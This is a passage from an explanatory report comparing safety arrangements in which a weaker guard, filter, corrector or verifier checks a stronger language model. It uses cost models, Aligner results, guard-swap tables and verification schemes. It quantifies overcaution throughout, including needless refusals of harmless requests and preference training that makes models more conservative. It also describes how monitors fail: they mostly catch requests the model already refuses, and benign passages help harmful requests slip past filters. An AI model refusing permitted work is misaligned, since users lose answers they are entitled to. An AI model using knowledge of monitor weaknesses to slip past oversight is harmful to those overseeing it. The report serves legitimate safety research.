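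Claude models other than Fable also have fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 hands some cybersecurity requests, such as writing exploits, to Opus 4.8. It doesn't hand off biology requests, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, and its filters, which are similar to Fable's, pass dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, which is itself filtered for cybersecurity. The filters block attempts to extract the models' hidden reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

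The effect on Opus 5's test scores was small. Vals AI (2026) found that counting its fallbacks as failures lowered the Vals Index from 74.82% to 74.47% and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 84.64% to 81.27%. A general-knowledge test changed by 0.01 points. As with Fable, these differences measure how much the replacement model contributed. They don't measure what Opus 5 would have scored if it had answered the flagged requests itself.

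## How does the price of added safety change as the gap widens?

Anthropic accepted worse answers for biologists because it expected its filters to prevent a greater harm. Any developer who adds a second model for safety makes the same kind of trade. The capability gap between the two models affects both how much worse the answers get and how much harm the second model prevents, so a wider gap doesn't always make the trade worse.

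### A cost model

Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the second model catches, and H the harm avoided each time. Let u be the rate of needless intervention in harmless requests, and V the value a user loses each time. Then, per request,

benefit = π × t × H

cost = (1 − π) × u × V.

The benefit is larger than the cost when

H / V > (1 − π)u / (πt).

The right-hand side is the number of needless interventions for each harmful request caught. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter at its medium threshold stopped 9,990 harmless requests and 900 harmful ones, a ratio of about 11. Preventing one harmful answer therefore has to be worth at least 11 times what a harmless user loses.

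A developer needs a common unit to compare H with V, such as the value of one right answer. The table uses the same invented service and assumes that the generator would have answered 90% of the stopped harmless requests correctly. The last two columns give the lowest H at which the filter is worth having.

| What happens to stopped requests | Right answers lost | Break-even H if the filter catches 90% | Break-even H if it catches 60% |
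|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback, 5 points less accurate | 500 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fallback, 40 points less accurate | 3,996 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Refusal | 8,991 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

If preventing one harmful answer is worth five right answers, the close fallback is clearly worthwhile. The distant fallback is worthwhile only with the better filter, and refusal isn't worthwhile with either filter. For weapon recipes, H is so large that every option is clearly worthwhile.

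The model also gives a rule for setting the threshold. If a request has probability p of being harmful, the filter should stop it when pH is greater than (1 − p)V, or

p > V / (V + H).

If H is ten right answers, the filter should stop anything more than 0.5% likely to be harmful when the fallback is 5 points worse, and anything more than 3.8% likely when it is 40 points worse. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old fallback should therefore make the filter less strict, unless H has grown as fast as V. The rule assumes that the filter's score is an accurate probability.

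The rates have to describe the whole system, because the generator refuses some requests on its own. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that safety monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a harmful request the model would refuse as one it would answer. Catching a request that the generator would have refused anyway prevents nothing, so a filter's usual test score overstates t. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) notes that the threshold that classifies prompts best isn't necessarily the one that best balances harmful answers against needless refusals once the generator is included.

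As with ReFuse, the guard's effect has to be measured against the refusals the model makes without it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. Adding a guard model with 8 billion parameters raised that to 26%, so users lost about one in five of the answers they would have received.

### Which terms the gap moves

A wider gap most clearly raises V, which with a fallback is the difference in accuracy between the two models on the diverted requests. If the gap widened by 10 points, the example service would lose only about 1,000 more right answers per million requests with the filter, because the filter diverts just 1% of harmless requests. With a reviewer, which rewrites every answer, the service would lose about 15,000 more, based on Zhang and Shrestha's estimate of 1.5 points lost for each additional 10 points of gap. That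 estimate comes from reviewers looking for mistakes, however, and may not hold for reviewers looking for harm.

H may also rise, because a more powerful generator can give an attacker more help. With a fallback, the harm avoided is the difference between the help an attacker would get from each model. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, H was probably small for the affected requests, since the fallback, Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. A much weaker fallback would have been less useful to both attackers and honest programmers. Whether a wider gap makes a fallback less worthwhile therefore depends on whether V or H grows faster.

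The evidence on t is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that larger guard models consistently detected more unsafe content than smaller ones from the same family. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma outperformed the 9-billion one, and that Llama Guard 3 did better with 1 billion parameters than with 8 billion. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 4 billion parameters matched the accuracy of a model with 26 billion, although the larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token. These comparisons vary the size of the guard, so they don't show whether a given guard catches less as the generator it protects improves.

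### Aligner's scores by generator

The cost model can't predict whether a wider gap raises or lowers the net benefit, so this has to be measured. Ji and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, testing three sizes of their trained corrector, Aligner, on 11 generators. Its effect on the strongest generators' accuracy was close to zero, while its effects on safety and helpfulness were much larger.

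For these tests, Ji and colleagues used 700 prompts each from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two collections of harmful requests. A judge compared each corrected answer with the original, and the score is

ω = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws) × 100%.

A score of +4.1% on 700 prompts means that the corrected answers won about 29 more comparisons than they lost. That could be 364 wins and 336 losses, or 29 wins, no losses and 671 draws. The score also doesn't measure the size of each improvement, so removing bomb instructions counts the same as softening a rude phrase.

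The table gives the HarmfulQA scores for eight of the generators.

| Generator | Harmlessness: 2B / 7B / 13B corrector | Helpfulness: 2B / 7B / 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +65.3 / +70.7 / +75.9 | +22.6 / +38.2 / +3.4 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +25.9 / +22.1 / +32.3 | +11.3 / −5.7 / +12.6 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +27.6 / +28.6 / +35.0 | +18.6 / +15.5 / +30.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | +32.6 / +33.6 / +33.3 | +26.9 / −1.0 / +7.3 |
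| Llama2-70B-Chat | +7.2 / +4.1 / +7.6 | +21.3 / −6.6 / +6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.4 / +7.0 / +7.7 | +3.6 / +8.4 / +7.6 |
| Claude 2 | +14.4 / +42.1 / +28.6 | +48.0 / +69.4 / +45.9 |
| GPT-4 | +29.2 / +28.0 / +20.1 | +12.5 / +16.3 / +25.1 |

Harmlessness rose in all 33 combinations of generator and corrector, on both sets of prompts. Helpfulness fell in only three combinations, all with the 7B corrector on HarmfulQA. On BeaverTails, the same corrector made Llama2-70B-Chat 5.2% more helpful and Llama2-7B-Chat 19.9% more helpful, so those losses depend on the choice of prompts.

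The change in helpfulness does not rise or fall steadily with the generator's strength or the corrector's size. With the 7B corrector, helpfulness changed by −5.7%, +15.5% and −6.6% for the three Llama2 models, from smallest to largest. GPT-4 gained more than GPT-3.5 on both measures. For Llama2-70B-Chat, helpfulness changed by +21.3% with the smallest corrector, −6.6% with the 7B corrector and +6.3% with the largest.

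With 700 prompts and no draws, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the drop of 6.6% might not be a real loss. Chance is unlikely to explain the 28-point difference between the 2B and 7B correctors on the same generator. But these correctors also differ in base model as well as size, because Ji and colleagues built the 2B corrector on Google's Gemma and the other two on Llama 2.

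The initial safety of a generator's answers explains the harmlessness scores better than the generator's capability does. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, and its scores rose most. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were already safer on average than the corrected answers in Aligner's training data, so there was little left to improve.

### What the judge rewarded

GPT-4's +28.0% gain in harmlessness overstates the safety benefit by an unknown amount. GPT-4 often refused harmful requests outright, and Ji and colleagues explain that these terse refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness until the corrector expanded them. Expanding a refusal may make for a better reply, but it avoids no harm in the cost model, because a bare refusal already gives an attacker nothing.

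The instructions to the judge, which was also GPT-4, probably encouraged such scores. It was instructed to choose the more harmful or toxic answer and avoid calling the two equal. For helpfulness, it had a separate prompt with instructions to disregard safety. Such a judge may prefer an answer that complies with a harmful request, so a drop in helpfulness can be what the developer wanted.

The judge doesn't seem to have been biased in a way that people would notice. In a double-blind check of the 2B corrector on four generators, human scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were within 4 points of the judge's. For GPT-4's answers, the human scores were +14.0% for helpfulness and +25.4% for harmlessness, compared with the judge's +12.5% and +29.2%.

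GPT-4 can also revise its own answers, and comparing the two methods shows what is lost by using a weaker corrector. Ji and colleagues averaged the results over the two sets of prompts.

| Who revises GPT-4's answers | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a self-critique prompt | +26.6% | +15.3% |
| GPT-4, with prompts from Constitutional AI | +20.0% | +9.7% |
| Aligner-7B | +17.5% | +26.9% |

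In Constitutional AI, a model revises its answers according to written principles. The weaker corrector gained 11.6 points more in harmlessness than self-critique did, but 9.1 points less in helpfulness. Both of its scores still rose above those of the original answers.

### The cost on harmless requests

BeaverTails and HarmfulQA can't measure the capability-loss term because every prompt in them is meant to draw out harmful responses, so in the model π is 1 and 1 − π is 0. Measuring that term requires tests with harmless requests.

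*Aligner* reports in its summary that the 7B corrector raises helpfulness by an average of 68.9%, but this figure comes from two tests. One asks for sympathetic replies to people describing an emotional experience (+82.5%), and the other for summaries of dialogues (+55.2%). On the two sets of harmful prompts, helpfulness rose by an average of 21.9%. The 68.9% figure mostly reflects how well the corrector adds warmth and tidies summaries, so it is a poor guide to what users gain or lose when a corrector makes answers safer.

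The harmless tests include strong generators. The 7B corrector's gain on summaries was 98.8% for Llama2-7B-Chat, 70.1% for Llama2-70B-Chat and 6.2% for GPT-4. On MT-Bench, which has 80 varied instructions, GPT-4's score rose by 5%, a net gain of four answers if the score uses the same formula. Ji and colleagues also cite a community report in which the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval, which also tests ordinary instructions, from 55.0% to 58.3%. That win rate is adjusted for length, so longer answers alone shouldn't explain the rise. On these tests, the gain shrank as the generators improved, much as in mathematics, but it didn't become a loss.

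These requests were harmless and looked harmless. A safety corrector is more likely to do damage when a harmless answer resembles a harmful one. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested three correctors on answers to XSTest prompts, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless. One of the three, w2s-aligner, appears to be the 7B Aligner, since its instructions are almost identical to Aligner's.

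Two of the correctors return only a rewritten answer, so Azmat and colleagues counted an answer as judged harmful if its rewrite shared little wording with the original. They used three measures of overlap, so the table gives ranges. The share of harmless answers can be calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

| Corrector | Parameters | Harmful answers changed | Harmless answers changed |
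|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner | 2B | 78% | 2% |
| w2s-aligner | 7B | 86–90% | 16–22% |
| ethical-aligner | 7B | 99% | 97–99% |

The smallest corrector interfered least with harmless answers, partly because it first decides whether an answer is harmful and changes only those it judges harmful. It also missed more harmful answers than any other corrector. The two 7B correctors differ widely in u, so size predicts u poorly.

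A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, and Azmat and colleagues didn't score the changed harmless answers separately. They used three reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, to compare w2s-aligner's rewrites with the originals. The rewrites won about 93% of the time on BeaverTails prompts and 73% on a set of ordinary user prompts, so more than a quarter of the rewrites on ordinary prompts were no improvement. The original answers came from small models with no instruction training, so a 7B corrector should improve them easily. A strong generator's answers would probably have won more often.

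### Training the stronger model on the corrections

A developer can also use a weak corrector to produce training data and then leave the corrector out of the product. Ji and colleagues had Alpaca-7B answer questions from Aligner's training set and had Aligner correct the answers. They then trained models of Alpaca-7B's size and larger on the results, comparing three training methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the corrected answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to tell preferred answers from others, then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Here the corrected answer counted as preferred, so Aligner's corrections replaced the usual human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but skips the reward model and trains the main model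 to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

The table gives average changes over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Model trained | Corrector | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
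| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | 13B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

Harmlessness rose every time, while helpfulness rose with SFT and fell in three of the four runs with RLHF or DPO. The exception was RLHF on the 13B model, where helpfulness rose 46.0% on BeaverTails but fell 2.9% on HarmfulQA. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses to models becoming conservative and giving less informative answers. They add that safety is easier to raise than helpfulness because a model can refuse to answer.

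The corrections can't be the whole cause, since SFT used the same ones and made the models more helpful. One possible explanation is that a corrected answer differs from its original mainly in being more cautious. RLHF and DPO reward whatever distinguishes the two, so they may push a model well beyond the caution in the examples, while SFT only trains it to imitate the corrected answers.

Preference training doesn't always cause these losses, either. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues put Alpaca2-7B through three rounds of RLHF and DPO, using Aligner's corrections of the model's own answers as new training data. Safety improved, and helpfulness rose with each round.

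The largest loss in the table occurred with Alpaca-7B, which is no larger than its corrector, so a wide gap didn't cause that loss. The 70B model had the smallest gain from SFT, but its corrector was also a different size, and the table has no RLHF or DPO results for the 70B model. All the trained models started with little safety training, unlike a current commercial generator.

### Stronger and weaker guards

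*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the second model's strength. It introduces a guard for research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The guard checks the request, the plan, the sources and the finished report. It stops the work if it finds severe harm and rewrites milder problems, so it acts as both a filter and a reviewer. The test has 828 queries, including harmless ones worded to resemble attacks.

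In the guard-swap study, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the reports throughout, and only the model acting as guard changed.

| Guard | Attacks blocked | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | 13.73% |
| GPT-4o | 53.61% | 3.73% |
| o4-mini | 53.73% | 6.51% |
| GPT-5 | 62.53% | 5.90% |

GPT-5 blocked the most attacks, but it refused more harmless queries than GPT-4o, a weaker guard. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between strictness and tolerance. That fits GPT-5 and GPT-4o but not o4-mini, which blocked almost exactly as many attacks as GPT-4o while refusing many more harmless queries.

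The percentages probably understate the needless refusals. Every figure in the table matches a whole number of queries out of 830, so both columns seem to be shares of the whole test rather than of the attacks and harmless queries separately. If so, the GPT-5 guard blocked 519 attacks, which leaves at most 311 harmless queries, and it refused 49 of them, or at least 16%. For the GPT-4o guard, the figure would be at least 10%. The GPT-5 guard blocked 74 more attacks than the GPT-4o guard but also refused 18 more harmless queries. That would be a good trade on this test, but ordinary traffic contains far more harmless requests per attack.

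All three guards also reduced needless refusals compared with having no guard. Most of the drop came when Huang and colleagues added the check on the request, which cut the rate from 13.73% to 6.39%. The guard may have rewritten awkward requests into forms that the generator would answer.

Huang and colleagues also kept o4-mini as the guard and changed the generator.

| Generator | Attacks blocked, without → with guard | Needless refusals, without → with guard |
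|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.65% → 53.98% | 3.98% → 6.02% |
| o4-mini | 32.41% → 53.73% | 13.73% → 6.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.37% → 60.96% | 13.49% → 6.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.66% → 58.07% | 15.18% → 6.63% |
| GPT-5 | 47.34% → 57.36% | 15.70% → 6.16% |

When GPT-5 was the generator, the guard was the weaker model. The guard added about 10 points of protection, less than it did for any other generator, partly because GPT-5 already blocked the most attacks without the guard. GPT-5's needless refusals fell by more than 9 points, the largest drop in the table. Only GPT-4o, which rarely refused harmless queries on its own, refused more of them with the guard.

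Scores for the reports' depth, coherence and other qualities rose with every generator. These scores are weaker evidence, because the guard that edits the final report also grades it. In the guard-swap study, the o4-mini guard had the best overall report score, ahead of GPT-5, but each guard may have been grading by its own standard. The scores also don't show whether a report's facts are right, so a weaker guard could have removed correct material without lowering them.

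### Measuring all three together

No published study seems to vary a measured capability gap and track helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness on the same answers. Ji and colleagues come closest. They report all three measures for 33 combinations of models, but they use a different set of questions for each measure, so we can't tell from the scores whether an answer that became safer also became less accurate. The size of each gap is also unknown without the correctors' own scores on those questions.

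Lou and colleagues also tested Stream Aligner on helpfulness, harmlessness, mathematics and summaries, but their mathematics correctors were specialists, so we can't infer from a gain in accuracy there what a safety corrector does to a correct solution. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, built correctors for six kinds of harm, but each is a small set of extra weights added to the generator, so the two are nearly the same model, with no real gap between them. Zhang and Shrestha measured the gap for every pair but scored only accuracy.

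## Which arrangements keep the stronger model's capability?

A weaker model does the most damage when its own text replaces a better answer. Developers can improve the weaker model at its current job by training a corrector to leave good answers unchanged or retraining a filter to block fewer harmless requests. They can also limit it to choosing between finished answers, passing doubtful ones to a stronger check, or raising an alarm. Or they can give it evidence it couldn't produce itself, such as the results of running a program.

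### Choosing between finished answers

In Zhang and Shrestha's alternative to review, both models answer the question separately and a selector returns one of the two answers unchanged. The selector is a small statistical classifier, not a language model. It estimates how likely each answer is to be right from measurements such as the length of each answer, the probability each model gave to its own words, and whether the two answers agree. It returns the weaker model's answer only if that answer has the higher estimate.

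| Arrangement | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Computing cost compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Selector | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

The selector was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one. More than half of the 2.7 points comes from avoiding damage, and the rest is the selector's gain over the stronger model. The selector was clearly better than review by the weaker model in 28 of the 48 pairs and clearly worse in none.

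Review takes more compute than selection because the reviewer reads the generator's whole answer before writing its own, while the second model in selection reads only the question. The multiples are high partly because the models in a pair were often similar in size, and the less accurate one sometimes had more parameters. In the earlier example, review by a 3-billion-parameter model adds about 8% to the generator's compute, and a separate answer would add about 4%. If writing a token takes four times as much compute as reading one, selection and review by the weaker model take about the same amount.

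The selector gained only about 15% of the 7.6 points that a perfect choice would have gained, and in programming its gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Jev, a commercial judging model that reads both answers, gained 4.1 points. A simpler rule, which returns whichever answer has the higher average token probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to train the selector, as well as the models' token probabilities, which a customer who receives only text doesn't have.

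Accuracy depends on what decides the final answer. On mathematics and knowledge questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, the stronger model was right 73.2% of the time, and the selector chose correctly 79.4% of the time. When the weaker model read both solutions and wrote the final answer itself, it was right only 58% to 62% of the time, depending on which solution came first.

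Weak models may do better if they only judge several answers by the stronger model, without adding answers of their own. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) drew 16 answers to each question from one generator. Copies of two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, then approved or rejected each answer, following different instructions. One copy might check the arithmetic step by step while another looked for logical gaps. The system returned the answer with the most approvals.

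The table compares this with a single answer and with a majority vote among the 16, which needs no verifiers.

| Generator | Task | Single answer | Majority vote | Verifiers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 68.3% | 77.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 73.3% | 76.3% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | Graduate science | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | Programming | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mathematics | 64.7% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
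| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Knowledge | 68.0% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Graduate science | 45% | 45% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Programming | 84% | 84% | 88% |

The verifiers improved on a single answer in seven of eight cases, which Lifshitz and colleagues present as weak models improving stronger ones. But for GPT-4o, the majority vote did at least as well every time. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the verifiers beat the vote, but they weren't always weaker than the generator, since GPT-4o-mini alone outscored it in mathematics (69.0%) and programming (86%). In the other two subjects, where the verifiers were weaker, they beat the vote by two questions out of 300 in knowledge and four out of 100 in science.

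These results show that weak models can choose among a stronger model's answers without doing much harm, but they give little evidence that the weak models add anything to a vote. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) doesn't settle this either. It reports that a combination of weak verifiers brought 8-billion-parameter models within 1.6% of a majority vote among 70-billion-parameter ones, but the small models also wrote the answers.

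A selector can't repair an answer, for example by deleting one dangerous step from an otherwise useful response. If all 16 candidates contain instructions for a bomb, it returns one of them, unless the developer also lets it refuse, which makes it a filter as well. Extra candidates could improve safety when the generator complies with a harmful request only some of the time, but the selector would have to check for harm, and the selectors in these experiments checked for correct answers.

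### Acting only when confident

When there is only one answer, the weaker model can still limit its judgments to cases where its confidence is high. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when a system should rely on a cheap check and when it should use a reliable strong check, such as a person or a full set of tests. The cheap check only scores the answer from 0 to 1, and the system then accepts the answer, rejects it, or sends it to the strong check.

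Let one strong check cost 1 unit, passing a wrong answer cost A units, and rejecting a right one cost B. If w is the probability that the answer is right, the expected costs are

accept: A(1 − w)

reject: B × w

strong check: 1.

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. Here w is the probability that the answer is correct, and A and B are the losses from accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, measured as multiples of the loss from one strong check. Accepting is better than checking when w is above 1 − 1/A, and rejecting is better than checking when w is below 1/B. If A is 10 and B is 5, the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.2.

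| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 4.25 | 1 | Check |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 1 | Check |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 1 | Reject |

If both kinds of mistake are cheap enough, no middle band remains and the strong check is never worth its price.

The rule assumes that the score is calibrated, so that 95% of the answers with a score of 0.95 are right. If only 80% of them are, accepting one has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2 units, twice the loss from checking it, but the rule still accepts it. A new generator can make the old scores too low because it is right more often. It can also make them too high, since Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong answers.

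Even with a calibrated check, the system saves strong checks only if many scores are close to 0 or 1. If the generator is right 80% of the time, a check that scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because every answer lands in the middle band.

Kiyani and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need calibration. It sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the strong check anyway and moves the thresholds according to the results. Suppose that the developer is willing to accept 15% of wrong answers unchecked. Each time the strong check finds a wrong answer that had scored above the upper threshold, the threshold rises by 0.85 of a step. Each time it finds a wrong answer that had scored below, the threshold falls by 0.15 of a step. The two movements balance when 15% of the wrong answers score above the threshold. (The steps are larger when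 spot checks are rarer, to make up for the answers nobody checked.)

This keeps the error rate near the target over many requests, but only on average. The system could pass far more than 15% of the wrong answers in chemistry if it passed a smaller share in other subjects.

They tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, with checks on each digit as the model proposed it.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
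|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 10% error target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With the 1% target, the system came within 1.1 points of the best result while using 46% fewer strong checks. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak check was less decisive. On those problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. These experiments treated the strong check as always correct, but a person or a larger model doing the checking could make mistakes.

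The same rule could govern a safety filter, with w as the probability that an answer is harmless. Anthropic's probe is a version with only the upper threshold, since it never refuses anything itself. The number of harmful answers released depends on where the developer sets that threshold. Suppose that 1,000 answers a day score between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85. Lowering the upper threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 avoids 1,000 strong checks a day and lets about 850 harmless answers through without delay, but it also releases about 150 harmful ones, which few developers would accept if those answers were weapon recipes.

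### Disagreement as an alarm

A second model can also signal that something may be wrong and leave the next step to the rest of the system. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprised a second model is by the generator's answer. The second model, or verifier, writes nothing. It reads the question and the answer, and the system records the probability p that it would have given to each token. The score is

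exp(−average of log p),

so an answer made of words that the verifier finds unlikely gets a high score.

The detection figures here give the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the average over 15 pairs of models was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. On school mathematics, the average was only 0.62, compared with 0.58. On trivia questions without a reference passage, the generator's own uncertainty detected wrong answers better, at 0.78 compared with 0.75.

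Asking the verifier whether the answer was correct worked much worse than measuring its surprise. On MMLU pairs more than five points apart, its stated judgment scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while its surprise scored 0.75. Small models may therefore hold information about an answer that asking for a verdict doesn't bring out.

The verifier was never the weaker model in these tests, and surprise worked poorly when the two models were close in accuracy. It scored only 0.58 in the two MMLU pairs whose accuracies were within a point of each other. On trivia questions with a passage, it scored 0.42 for one such pair, so surprise tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana expect the signal to weaken as the verifier loses its lead. However, *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), which compares several sampled answers from each model, reports that a weaker verifier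 could still improve error detection for Llama-3-70B on trivia questions, though this is an estimate of the best achievable result rather than a test of a finished detector.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested weaker verifiers directly. The stronger model gives an answer supported by three to five separate claims. The weaker model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks least justified. If challenged, the stronger model defends or revises its answer. The system marks an answer as trusted only if the weaker model accepts it without any revision. The table converts their results on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, into approximate alarm rates.

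| Stronger model | Weaker verifier | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 46% |

GPT-5.4-mini caught nearly every error, but it also flagged almost half of the right answers. If it then rewrote everything it had flagged, it would put those right answers at risk. Using the flags only to trigger further checks avoids that risk, although 57% of the questions would need a check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Sedoc and colleagues found that the signal from weaker pairs could disappear or even reverse, so that accepted answers were less accurate than the rest. Flags that are useful on one set of questions can therefore mislead on questions beyond the verifier's knowledge.

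A simpler alarm has the second model answer the question separately and goes off when the two answers differ. With stronger verifiers, this signal scored 0.90 in school mathematics, the best of any there. Gorbett and Jana note that it takes more compute, because the verifier has to write an answer. Zhang and Shrestha's results allow an estimate for weaker verifiers. In mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, the weaker model was wrong on 28% to 32% of the questions that the generator had answered correctly, so the alarm would go off for about three in ten right answers. It would also go off for the 18% to 28% of the generator's wrong answers where the weaker model was right, and for an unknown number where the two models gave different wrong answers.

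An alarm prevents harm only if the system withholds the answer until something else has checked it. Disagreement between the models is also a poor sign of danger. If both models have learned how to make a poison, an accurate recipe will produce no disagreement and won't trigger the alarm.

### Evidence that the reviewer lacks

Outside evidence makes the weaker model's job easier without reducing its role. In the clearest controlled comparison, by Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B rejected most of the good patches when it didn't have the official test results and none when it did.

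Evidence also helps a reviewer that rewrites outputs. The trained corrector of Welleck and colleagues broke far fewer working programs when it received a reliable comment on whether each one worked.

In both cases, the evidence alone nearly settled the question. A relevant text may help much less. Gorbett and Jana ran their trivia questions with and without a passage to read. The verifier's surprise predicted errors less well with the passage (0.66) than without it (0.75), although the two averages cover slightly different sets of pairs. Both models received the passage, so the verifier had no information that the generator lacked, and the passage may also have changed which errors the generator made. A fairer test of retrieved sources would keep the generator's answers fixed and give the sources only to the verifier.

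Evidence that an output is correct doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that breaks into a computer can pass every test of whether it works, and a reliable source can confirm that a dangerous procedure is accurate. Extra text can also weaken a safety check. She and colleagues found that harmless encyclopedia passages made the filters they tested miss more harmful requests. A reviewer meant to stop harm needs evidence about harm, such as a record of what the program did to other machines in an isolated test.
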